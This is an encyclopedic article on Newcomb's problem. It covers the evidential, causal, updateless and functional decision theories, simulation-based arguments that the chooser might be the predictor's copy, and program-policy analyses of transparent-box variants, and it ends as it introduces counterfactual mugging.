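# Newcomb's Problem with Agents as Programs: What Follows If the Predictor Can Read the Code

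## Newcomb's problem and the idea of an agent as a program

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose among its options. A predictor forecasts which of two ways of collecting money a person will choose and sets out the money accordingly, and then the person chooses. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Two ordinary rules of rational choice give opposite answers, and philosophers still disagree about which rule to reject. One approach is to treat the person as a computer program whose code the predictor can read, and ask which program would collect the most money.

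### The problem and its payoffs

In Nozick's version, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including choices in this very situation, presents you with two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the box with the uncertain contents (one-boxing). The predictor put the million in that box if it expected you to one-box, and left it empty if it expected you to two-box or to choose at random, for example by tossing a coin. The contents are fixed before you choose, and you know all these rules.

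Most later versions make the $1,000 box transparent and call the other one the opaque box. Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, only that you are almost certain it has foreseen your choice correctly. The payoffs are:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

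### The two arguments

The expected-value argument favours taking one box. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly get the million if you one-box and $1,000 if you two-box.

How good must the predictor be for this to work? Let p be the probability that the prediction is correct, and suppose that you value money in proportion to the amount. One-boxing then has an expected value of 1,000,000p dollars. Two-boxing yields $1,000 when the predictor is right and $1,001,000 when it is wrong, so its expected value is

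1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p.

One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy p must exceed 0.5005. This threshold is close to one half because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz calculates that with a 95% accurate predictor, one-boxing has an expected value of 950,000 and two-boxing 51,000.

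The calculation assumes that p is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) makes this an explicit condition of the problem. A high overall success rate does not guarantee it. If 99% of people one-boxed, a predictor that always guessed "one box" would be right 99% of the time, but it would fill the box for everyone, so two-boxers would get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

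The dominance argument favours taking both boxes. By the time you choose, the million is either in the opaque box or not, and nothing you do now will change that. Two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. You are $1,000 better off either way, so you can ignore the probabilities. Schwarz adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside the box and wants you to have as much money as possible. Whatever she saw, she would signal you to take both, and you know this without waiting for the signal.

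A natural reply is that dominance reasoning fails when the states of the world depend on the act. A student might reason that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. She forgets that studying makes passing more likely. Many readers of *Scientific American* made the same objection to two-boxing after Martin Gardner described the puzzle in his 1973 column. Nozick answered them the following year in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. He had formulated the rule that dominance applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and then rejected it because of cases like Newcomb's problem.

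Nozick imagined a man who knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of a hereditary disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers toward scholarship. The man has the gene if and only if S is his father. He would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the man's career cannot change who his father was. The choice and the disease are correlated, yet dominance still seems to apply. Nozick concluded that correlation does not defeat the dominance argument unless the act influences the state, and in Newcomb's problem it does not. He added that a parallel case cannot settle the matter by itself, because whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder than the baseball case might also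 make its answer different.

One-boxers point out that people who took one box mostly left with a million dollars, that people who took both mostly left with a thousand, and that money is the only goal in the problem. Two-boxers accept these figures. Nozick stressed that they expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it right to take both boxes, so they are not trying to outwit the predictor. Schwarz compares one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer than people who fly economy, although buying a business-class ticket will not make anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxers got rich because the box in front of them was already full, and each of them passed up another $1,000.

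### Four decision theories

Each argument has a general theory behind it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells it to choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the difference compactly, with A for the act and U for the utility, the measure of how good the outcome is for the agent:

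- EDT picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the expected utility given that the agent does a.
- CDT picks the act a with the highest E(U(a)), the expected utility if something outside the situation set the act to a and left everything that does not causally depend on the act as it was.

For EDT the probability of a full box is p if you one-box and 1 − p if you two-box, which gives the sums above. For CDT the probability of a full box is q for both acts. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing 1,000,000q + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q. Robert Stalnaker proposed a calculation of this kind in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. He replaced the probability of a prediction given the act with the probability that the prediction would have been made if you were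 to perform the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978 and distinguished the causal theory from the evidential one.

Two newer theories recommend one-boxing on other grounds. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), an agent finds the complete mapping from observations to actions that is best according to the beliefs it held before it observed anything. It then performs the action that this mapping assigns to what it has observed.

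*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would give the best outcome. An accurate predictor has a model of the same function, so an FDT agent expects the prediction to match whatever it chooses (with 99% probability if the predictor is 99% accurate), and it takes one box.

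### How people divide

Nozick observed in 1969 that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over which answer is right. The wiki entry *Newcomb's problem* cites his remark along with the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 39.0% accepted or leaned toward two-boxing, 31.2% accepted or leaned toward one-boxing, and about 30% gave some other answer. Decision theorists favored two-boxing much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of them chose two boxes and 21% chose one, though only 48 answered.

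In the first 148 letters to Gardner, by contrast, 89 readers favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Five recommended some form of cheating, and the remaining 17 thought that the conditions were impossible or that no such predictor could exist. Isaac Asimov wrote that he would take both boxes without hesitation and willingly give up the million as a gesture in favour of free will.

Some letter writers said their answer depended on timing. If the predictor had not yet made its forecast when they began to think about the problem, they would do their best to become one-boxers, because their thinking could still affect the forecast. If the forecast came first, they would take both boxes. Causal decision theorists can agree with one-boxers about what to do before the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal decision theory can approve of cultivating a disposition to one-box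 ahead of time, while still holding that one-boxing itself is irrational.

### Programs, inputs and policies

Describing the agent as a program makes that earlier choice precise. A program is an explicit procedure that takes an input, which is whatever the agent observes before acting, and returns an action. The LessWrong essay *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* turns the puzzle into a programming task. You submit code, a competent human programmer reads it, and the programmer fills the boxes according to what the code will do. In a second version your code faces a series of cases. In some of them the reader fills the boxes by prediction, and in others chance decides the contents. The code receives an input telling it which kind of case it faces. Three lines are enough for this:

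```
def A(filled_by):
    if filled_by == "predictor": return "one box"
    return "two boxes"
```

Here is another program for the same task. It works out the two expected values from the formulas above, using p = 1 for a reader who makes no mistakes and p = 0.5 for a fair coin:

```
def B(filled_by):
    p = 1.0 if filled_by == "predictor" else 0.5
    return "one box" if 1000000*p > 1001000 - 1000000*p else "two boxes"
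```

When the predictor fills the boxes, B compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns "one box". When the coin determines how they are filled, B compares 500,000 with 501,000 and returns "two boxes". A does no arithmetic, but it returns the same action as B for every input. The two programs therefore have the same policy, which is the complete mapping from inputs to actions.

With two inputs and two actions there are only four policies. Suppose that a program faces one case of each kind, and that in the random case a fair coin decides whether the opaque box holds the million. The expected totals are:

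| If the predictor fills the boxes | If a coin decides | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Two boxes | $1,501,000 |
| One box | One box | $1,500,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $502,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | $501,000 |

A and B both belong in the top row, as do infinitely many other programs, since a programmer can always add a step that doesn't change the output. Limiting the programs to a finite list requires extra restrictions. For instance, the variant in *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* allows only programs that halt within a fixed number of steps and contain no unreachable code.

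In the standard problem, the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes and which the predictor expected it to take, so A and B earn the same amount. The predictor also does not need to use the agent's own code. Dai describes an agent as source code S that receives an input X and returns an output Y. Any program that calls S on X will receive Y, and so will any program that calls S′ on X, where S′ is a differently written procedure that always gives the same outputs as S. If S returns "one box", so does S′, and a predictor that has worked through S′ will fill the box.

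UDT carries out its search at the level of policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives every input-output mapping f the score

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the weight that history receives if the agent implements f. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest score and, on receiving input X, returns f*(X). The scoring takes place before any input arrives. The order matters in problems where the payoff depends on what the agent would do on inputs it never receives, which Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* names as the class of problems these theories are meant for. A version of Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent belongs to that class, because "the big box is full" and "the big box is empty" are then separate inputs.

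The reformulation replaces the question "what should I do now?" with "which program does best, given that the predictor can work out its outputs?" To answer it, one lists the candidate programs, or just their policies, and compares what each would earn. In the standard problem the agent always sees the same thing before choosing, one box with $1,000 and one closed box, so there is a single input and there are two policies. One-boxing earns $1,000,000 and two-boxing earns $1,000. The other two amounts in the payoff table, $1,001,000 and $0, require a wrong prediction, so no program can earn them from a predictor that has correctly worked out its output. People on both sides of the original dispute would submit the one-boxing program, but they disagree about whether an agent already facing the boxes should choose as that program does.

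## 2006: if the predictor runs a copy of you, you might be the copy

Causal decision theory normally recommends two-boxing because nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes. But it may recommend one-boxing if the predictor makes its forecast by running a copy of you and you cannot tell whether you are the person or the copy. The copy chooses before the predictor fills the boxes, and its choice determines whether the million goes in.

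Several people had this idea independently. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, published it on his blog in November 2005 under the title *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and a blogger called Count Iblis posted it a month later. Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, set it out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), which mentions that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on it twenty years earlier. In 1979, David Lewis had named simulation as the best way to predict a person, but he did not ask whether the person choosing might be the simulation.

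### Aaronson's argument

Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior. He admits that this sounds circular, but he concludes from it that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

Aaronson argues that the predictor needs a perfect simulation of you even to get one yes-or-no answer right, because you can base that answer on anything you like. He imagines someone whose mind wanders to Camp Kirkville, where a counselor named Andrew once scolded him for hiding candy bars. "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar" has 27 letters, an odd number, so the person takes one box. A predictor could foresee this only if it knew about the camp and that the memory would surface at that moment. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", by analogy with NP-complete problems, where a fast method for one would give a fast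 method for all. Anyone who can reliably predict how many boxes you take could predict anything else about you, so he concludes that the predictor must be running a copy of you.

You then can't check whether you are the original, because the copy runs every test you run, such as pinching yourself. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a university lecture on free will, Aaronson states the causal step most directly. If you are the simulation and you choose both boxes, your choice causes the predictor to leave out the million afterward, so the cause comes before the effect as usual.

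A commenter named Boaz restated the idea in terms of circuits. You are free to choose which circuit to run, but you must then give that circuit to the predictor, so you want one that one-boxes. Aaronson agreed enthusiastically. Boaz's version is already close to the program view, and it works even if you know whether you are the copy.

Other commenters doubted that the task was you-complete. One pointed out that the choice might depend on only a small part of the brain. Another said that people have limited computing power and cannot really base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. Aaronson then clarified that the predictor must be able to predict your choice and anything else that might affect it. If you settled on an answer years ago, very little else may affect it. In the lecture he also agreed that limited data are often enough to make good predictions. He had once written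 a simple program to guess whether people would type "f" or "d" next, and it was right at least 70% of the time for most of them.

The argument could undermine itself if everyone accepted it. A predictor could then skip the simulation and just check whether a participant had heard of the argument, and participants would do better by two-boxing. In the comments on *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, Aaronson treated this as a game between predictors and participants. Predictors who expect only one-boxers stop checking and always put in the million. This makes two-boxing attractive, so predictors start checking again. He expected the share of two-boxers to settle somewhere between zero and one, at a level that depends on how noisy the predictors' information is.

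### How likely must it be that you are the copy?

Let q be the probability you assign to being the copy, and suppose the copy wants the real person to have as much money as possible. The table gives the real person's payoff in each case.

| Your choice | You are the person, and the copy took one box | You are the person, and the copy took both | You are the copy, and the person will take one box | You are the copy, and the person will take both |
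|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is $1,000 better if you are the person and $1,000,000 worse if you are the copy, whatever the other one does. Causal decision theory therefore recommends one box when

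1,000,000q > 1,000(1 − q),

which means that q must exceed 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. If you think that you are equally likely to be either, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing. Both Neal, in his 2026 paper, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, arrive at this figure.

The predictor's accuracy, R, does not appear in the condition, but it does matter to evidential decision theory, for which Neal calculates an advantage of 999,000R dollars. With R close to one, that is about twice the causal figure, because evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence that the other version of you chooses the same way.

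Neal wrote in 2006 that if you are the copy, the imaginary friend who can see into the box may not exist. If she does exist and understands the situation, she will tell you to take one box instead of both.

### Consciousness, concern and telling the two apart

Because the threshold is so low, the argument fails only if you are nearly certain that you are not the copy, or that the copy would not care about the person's money.

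One reason to be certain that you are the person is the view that a simulation has no experiences. You are having experiences, so q would be zero. Neal assumes the opposite view, functionalism, which holds that a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. He grants that someone who rejects functionalism should treat a simulating predictor like one that relies on statistics. But merely doubting functionalism doesn't justify doing so. If you think there is a 1% chance that the copy is conscious, and that you would then be equally likely to be the copy or the person, q is about 0.005, five times the threshold.

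Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to make the argument without a literal simulation. Perhaps an agent should identify with anything that is certain to act exactly as it does, since only behavior and function should matter. The agent would then have to take seriously the possibility that it is an entity in the predictor's mind, however the predictor made its forecast.

The argument also requires the copy to care about the real person. A reader asked Aaronson what the simulated you finds when it opens the box, and he answered that it doesn't matter. The simulation might find the million, find nothing, or vanish as soon as it has chosen. Knowing that you might be the simulation should affect what you do, but your goal is still to get money for the real person.

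Aaronson noticed that a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga depends on the opposite assumption about what a copy cares about. Austin Powers has an exact replica of Dr. Evil and threatens to punish the replica unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil, who cannot tell which of the two he is, has a reason to surrender only if the replica would care about its own fate more than the original's plans. Aaronson concluded that nobody can accept both solutions without finding an essential difference between the puzzles. He tentatively suggested that the difference is that Newcomb's problem specifies no reward for a simulation, so the real person's money is the only clear payoff to aim for.

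Neal considers a copy that doesn't care about the person. If you wouldn't care in that position, your choice matters to you only if you are the person, and causal decision theory recommends two-boxing again. He finds such indifference hard to make sense of, because who you are changes from minute to minute, and someone who didn't care about a near-duplicate would have no reason to care about their own future self. A copy that expects to end with the simulation might not accept the comparison with a future self, but it needs to care only a little. If it values the person's money at a fraction c of what the person does, then at q = 1/2 one-boxing is better whenever c exceeds 0.001.

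Finally, the person and the copy must each be unable to tell which one they are. Suppose the simulation has a flaw that the copy can notice. The copy then knows it is the copy and takes one box, while the person sees no flaw, takes both, and leaves with $1,001,000. One commenter on Aaronson's post joked about doing this, taking one simulated box so that the real him could have both real ones. Aaronson replied that the real person would do the same as the copy and take one box, with the million in it. A predictor with a noticeable flaw in its simulations would often be wrong, so a participant who trusts its record has some reason to think there is no such flaw.

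### When there are several runs, or perhaps none

If the predictor runs exactly one copy of you, it seems natural to assign equal probability to being the person and being the copy. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin to decide whether to run a copy. On heads, it runs none and decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it runs a copy and fills the box if the copy takes one box. This predictor is 75% accurate.

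The probability q that you are the copy depends on how you count. You would face the boxes whichever way the coin fell, so you might keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and divide it equally between person and copy, which gives q = 1/4. Or you might count three equally likely positions (the person after heads, the person after tails, the copy after tails), which gives q = 1/3. Philosophers call these methods halfing and thirding, and have the same dispute over the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether experimenters wake a woman once or twice, with no memory of the earlier waking.

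Here both answers are far above 1/1001, so halfers and thirders both take one box. They choose differently only when the predictor is very unlikely to run a copy. Let s be the probability that it runs one, and suppose that otherwise it fills the box without regard to you. Halfing gives q = s/2, so a halfer takes one box when s exceeds 2/1001. Thirding gives q = s/(1 + s), so a thirder takes one box when s exceeds 1/1000. Someone choosing a policy in advance would compare an expected gain of 1,000,000s dollars from taking one box with a sure loss of $1,000, and would also take one box when s exceeds 1/1000.

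The match between thirding and planning ahead is an instance of a theorem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997. If the world depends on the agent's policy only through exact copies of the agent, then causal decision theory with thirding always permits the policy that is best in advance.

With several copies, a single copy's choice may make no difference to the forecast. Neal supposes that the predictor's simulations are somewhat unreliable, so it runs three of them and goes with the majority. Each participant, real or simulated, randomizes and takes one box with probability p. You are equally likely to be any of the four. If you are one of the three copies, your choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected advantage of taking one box, in dollars, is therefore

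−(1/4) × 1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000.

If all four are certain to take one box, p is 1 and the second term disappears, so you would do $250 better by taking both. The two terms balance when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, which gives p ≈ 0.99983. This value of p also maximizes the person's expected payoff, at $1,000,000.08. The extra eight cents are enough for Neal's purpose of refuting the idea that the person and the copies are a single person who must always make the same choice. For a single run, Aaronson had calculated an expected payoff of 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1, so there is no such gain.

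Neal's formula also allows a much worse result. If you expect all the others to take both boxes, p is 0, the second term disappears again, and you should take both as well, so the person gets $1,000. Cooper and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to deviate, and they note that a problem can have several ratifiable policies. Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem shows that the best policy is among them, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will follow that one.

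Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to predictors and other agents that do not run exact copies, but only if the forecast varies continuously with the agent's probabilities. Nozick's rule against randomizing violates this condition, since the chance of a full box jumps from 0 to 1 when p, the probability of taking one box, reaches 1. Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that reads an agent's source code and computes p directly, without sampling the agent's choices. The method they try for this predictor gives advice that is neither intuitive nor consistent with the best policy.

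### Does the predictor lie to the copy?

Participants in Newcomb's problem know that the predictor has already filled the boxes. If the predictor says this to a copy, the statement is false, because the predictor fills the boxes only after the copy chooses. Some people object that this makes a supposedly trustworthy predictor a liar. The objection is awkward for Aaronson's argument, because a participant who believes the statement will conclude that she is the real person, making q, her probability of being the copy, zero.

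Neal takes the objection seriously. One of his conditions for a Newcomb problem is that participants know the setup, and someone who might be a simulation doesn't know whether her choice comes before or after the boxes are filled. If that disqualifies the case, he says, then no genuine Newcomb problem can have a very accurate predictor.

The predictor can avoid the lie by saying, "Either I am simulating you now, or I have already filled the boxes." This is true whether the real person or the simulation hears it. The new wording makes no difference to a participant who cares only about the real person's money. A participant who also wants to go on existing might refuse to answer, since the simulation will probably stop once she answers.

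Another commenter on Aaronson's post suspected that no commitment is binding in a simulated world, because whoever runs the simulation can wait for your choice and then decide what the boxes contain. Aaronson replied that you are trying to maximize your earnings in the real world, where boxes obey the ordinary laws of physics.

### Which predictors would have to run a copy?

Neal's 2026 paper divides predictors by how they work. He argues that the predictors people could build today would not run anything like a copy of you. They would sort participants into categories, such as people with a college education and high blood pressure, and forecast from how often earlier participants in each category had taken one box. Even modest accuracy would exceed 0.5005, the level above which evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing. Such a predictor holds only records of participants, so you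 can be certain you are not a copy inside it, and Neal thinks you should take both boxes.

He supports this with a simpler problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. If most people in the population are one-boxers, it puts the million in every participant's opaque box, and otherwise it puts the million in none of them. Suppose participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and think the two equally likely. A participant who considers herself typical and takes one box should then believe that the share is 80% with probability

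(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

As in the original problem, taking one box is evidence that the million is there, so evidential decision theory recommends it. But all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The usual objection to two-boxers, "Why aren't you rich?", therefore doesn't apply here.

Neal thinks prediction by category differs from this mainly in having more groups and more complicated causes. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading, and a predictor who might be using church membership lists or library records. He argues that if you knew exactly which influences connected your choice with the forecast, you would take both boxes whatever those influences were, so you should also take both without knowing.

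The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, had already rejected this kind of step. Your choice is evidence about the box only until you learn the cause, so the right choice can change once you learn it. Neal's examples make the stakes clear, but they will mostly persuade people who already reason causally about the simpler problem, and Neal suspects that some people would take one box even in that problem.

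Neal argues, however, that a predictor that is right 99.99% of the time would have to simulate thought in detail, because a participant's choice might depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. The simulation would have to include the room, which would need to be isolated from the outside world, and finish before the real participant began to deliberate.

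Perfect simulation is impossible even in principle, because no one can copy an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. Neal guesses that a conscious near-copy is possible, but that some people's near-copies would quite often choose differently from them. If a predictor could still simulate people well, he accepts the argument with q = 1/2, and causal decision theory recommends taking one box.

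If Neal is right, the intuition in favor of one-boxing is strongest in a case where causal decision theory also recommends it. He thinks this makes functional decision theory superfluous, because a model accurate enough to be conscious already gives a causal agent a reason to one-box. He leaves open whether some models are too accurate to count as prediction by category but not accurate enough to be conscious. But a participant who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the model is conscious should already take one box.

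### When the participant is a program

The obstacles to copying a person disappear when the participant is an AI on an ordinary digital computer. The predictor can duplicate the AI's state, run the duplicate in the same artificial environment on a faster machine, and predict the AI's choice perfectly. Neal considers this a different problem from Newcomb's, and he is not sure that the right choice for an AI is the right choice for a human.

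One of his doubts is about how many conscious beings there are. If two computers run the same AI with identical inputs, are there two beings or one? If there are two, does a single computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, also produce two? If there is only one, would a barely perceptible difference in color between the two environments make it two? If there are two beings, q is presumably 1/2, but if there is only one, it makes no sense to ask whether you are the original or the duplicate, and the calculation can't be done.

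A causal agent who relies on Aaronson's argument therefore needs to recognize copies of itself, including approximate or encrypted ones. It also needs to know how the predictor works. Suppose one predictor runs a duplicate of an AI, while another proves from the AI's code what it will do, without running it. Both always predict correctly, so a given choice earns the same from either. Unless it also regards the proof as a copy of itself, an AI that follows causal decision theory will take one box from the first predictor and both boxes from the second, and it will find the second predictor's opaque box empty.

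## 2006 to 2010: the predictor that knows the program's answer to every input

One-boxing programs earn more than two-boxing programs even when the predictor never runs them, and the argument for submitting a one-boxing program depends only on the program's outputs. The argument is easiest to follow in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, which the computer scientist Gary Drescher presented in his 2006 book *Good and Real*.

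### Drescher's transparent boxes

In the transparent version, you see whether the million is there before you choose. Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* gives the rule for filling the larger box. The predictor works out what you would do if you saw a million dollars in it. It puts the million in if you would take only that box and leaves the box empty if you would take both.

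Someone who can see inside the box knows the forecast and can react to it, so the predictor would have to know its own forecast before making it. Drescher points out that an opaque box prevents this regress. His transparent version prevents it by having the predictor suppose that the million is there and work out the program's output for that one input.

Drescher has also described the task in terms of code. The predictor has to find what the agent's source code returns when called with the million as its argument. The agent may never receive that input, because the predictor leaves the box empty if the code returns "two boxes". The forecast is still about what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty for an agent who would have taken one box on seeing the million. The agent then takes both boxes, which looks like a successful forecast of two-boxing,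 but by Drescher's standard the predictor has made a mistake.

### The argument in steps

Suppose that you must submit a program to a predictor who can read it, and that you know the rule for filling the boxes.

1. The program and its input fix the action. Given the same input, the program always returns the same action.
2. The predictor is perfect, so it can determine what the program would return for any input it might present.
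3. The rule for filling the boxes refers to nothing about the program except these outputs. The rule fixes the contents, the contents fix the input, and the input fixes what the program takes. Apart from chance events such as a coin toss, the payoff therefore depends only on the outputs.
4. Programs with the same policy earn the same amount, so it is enough to list the policies. With n possible inputs and two actions there are 2ⁿ of them.
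5. Work out what each policy earns, or what it earns on average if chance plays a part, and rank the policies.
6. Submit any program that has the top policy.

Step 1 excludes programs that use genuine randomness. A program with a built-in pseudo-random number generator still qualifies, because the code and the starting value determine the generator's numbers.

No step requires the predictor to run the program. Step 2 requires it to know the outputs, and there is often a shorter way to find them. Here is an example:

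```
def C(contents):
    total = 0
    for n in range(1, 101):
        total = total + n
    return "one box" if total == 5050 else "two boxes"
```

Running C takes a hundred additions. A reader who knows that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 can calculate 100 × 101/2 = 5,050 and fill the box. This also shows that C always gives the same output as a program whose only line is `return "one box"`.

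You could object that the reader has still simulated the relevant part of C, only very briefly. That is partly a dispute about the word "simulate", and the ranking comes out the same whichever way you settle it. (No method works for every possible program, which limits what predictors there can be.)

The steps also don't depend on which instance "you" are. The programmer compares what the policies earn, and she knows that she is not inside the predictor. In a footnote to *Good and Real*, Drescher considers the suggestion that you should take one box because you might be the simulation. If the real you assumes that it is real, the assumption is true, even if you cannot justify it, so no false conclusion about which choice pays more can follow from it. If one-boxing does pay more, there must be a reason for it that still holds when you know that you are real. Two-boxers can accept this argument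 and deny that any such reason exists.

### The four policies

With two inputs, a full box and an empty one, there are four policies. Under Drescher's rule they earn:

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | What the predictor does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |
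| Two boxes | One box | Leaves it empty | $0 |

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* (Dawn Drescher, 2022) names the two policies that depend on what the agent sees. A conformist takes one box if the million is there and both if it is not. A rebel, or contrarian, does the opposite.

The conformist ties with the program that always takes one box, because neither ever receives the input "empty". Even a small chance of an accident would break the tie. If one filled box in a thousand lost its million before the program saw it, the conformist would collect the $1,000 in those cases and the other program nothing, so the conformist would earn a dollar more on average.

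No policy earns $1,001,000. To collect it, a program would have to see the million and take both boxes, and the predictor never shows the million to a program that would do that.

The ranking is easier to accept as advice for a programmer deciding what to submit than for someone who can already see the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, as it does in the original problem. Evidential decision theory also recommends taking both, because once you have seen the money, taking one box gives you no further evidence that it is there. Drescher still recommends taking one box, a conclusion he calls "shockingly counter-intuitive". He argues that if you were to take both, the box would have been empty, even though it is in fact full and nothing can change that.

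Drescher prepares for this with an example about raising his right hand. In a deterministic universe, he defines a P-state as any state from which the laws of physics lead to his right hand being raised a billion years later. If he would like the universe to have been in a P-state a billion years ago, he only has to raise that hand now. Doing so does not cause or change the past, but he thinks he has as much choice about whether the universe was in a P-state as about whether to raise his hand. Many causal decision theorists would reply that a fact you cannot influence should not be a reason for acting, and Drescher admits that he has no formal theory of the "would" on which his argument depends.

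### When the forecast must match the act

People often describe the predictor more loosely, as someone who knows what you will do. Taken literally, this gives a different rule for the transparent boxes: the larger box must be full if the program in fact takes one box, and empty if it in fact takes both. The predictor's decision now determines what the program sees, and therefore the very action that the decision has to match. Checking both possibilities for each policy gives:

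| Policy | Can the box be full? | Can the box be empty? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | Yes | No | $1,000,000 |
| Conformist | Yes | Yes | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Always two boxes | No | Yes | $1,000 |
| Contrarian | No | No | None possible |

The conformist will take whichever action the predictor forecasts. The contrarian sees the forecast and does the opposite, taking both boxes if the predictor fills the box and only one if the predictor leaves it empty. No forecast about the contrarian can therefore be correct. Greater intelligence or computing power would not help, since the predictor may already understand the program completely.

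Drescher's predictor does not have this problem. It correctly predicts that the contrarian would take both boxes on seeing the million, so it leaves the box empty. The contrarian then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. This does not contradict the prediction, which was about what the contrarian would do if the box were full.

Under the matching rule, step 3 fails for these two policies, because their outputs do not settle what is in the box. The rule needs an addition. Dawn Drescher suggests that the predictor use a default for conformists and contrarians, and finds an empty box the more natural one. She also compares predictors that test different inputs. From her results one can work out what each policy earns:

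| Policy | Predictor tests only "full" | Predictor tests only "empty" | Predictor tests both and fills the box only if the program one-boxes each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always two boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Contrarian | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

The contrarian comes last under Drescher's rule but first when the predictor tests only what a program does on seeing an empty box. That predictor finds that the contrarian would take one box, so it fills the box. The contrarian then sees the million dollars and takes both boxes. A programmer therefore needs to know the predictor's exact rule before ranking the programs. Even without knowing which of these three predictors will read the code, though, a programmer can guarantee the million by writing a program that always takes one box.

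The last column also shows why step 5 ranks whole policies instead of choosing the best output for each input separately. A program that takes both boxes whatever it sees earns $1,000. Changing only its response to an empty box would reduce this to nothing, and changing only its response to a full box would make no difference. A search that changes one output at a time can therefore stop at $1,000, although changing both outputs together would earn $1,000,000.

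The original version of updateless decision theory, UDT1, chose the best output for the input that the agent had received, as McAllister describes. Wei Dai revised it in 2010 to deal with problems of this kind, and the new version, UDT1.1, ranks whole policies instead.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Drescher's problem, the best program at least receives the input that the predictor asked about, and gets the money. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which following the best policy can mean paying and getting nothing in return. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You first hear about the game after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for your money.

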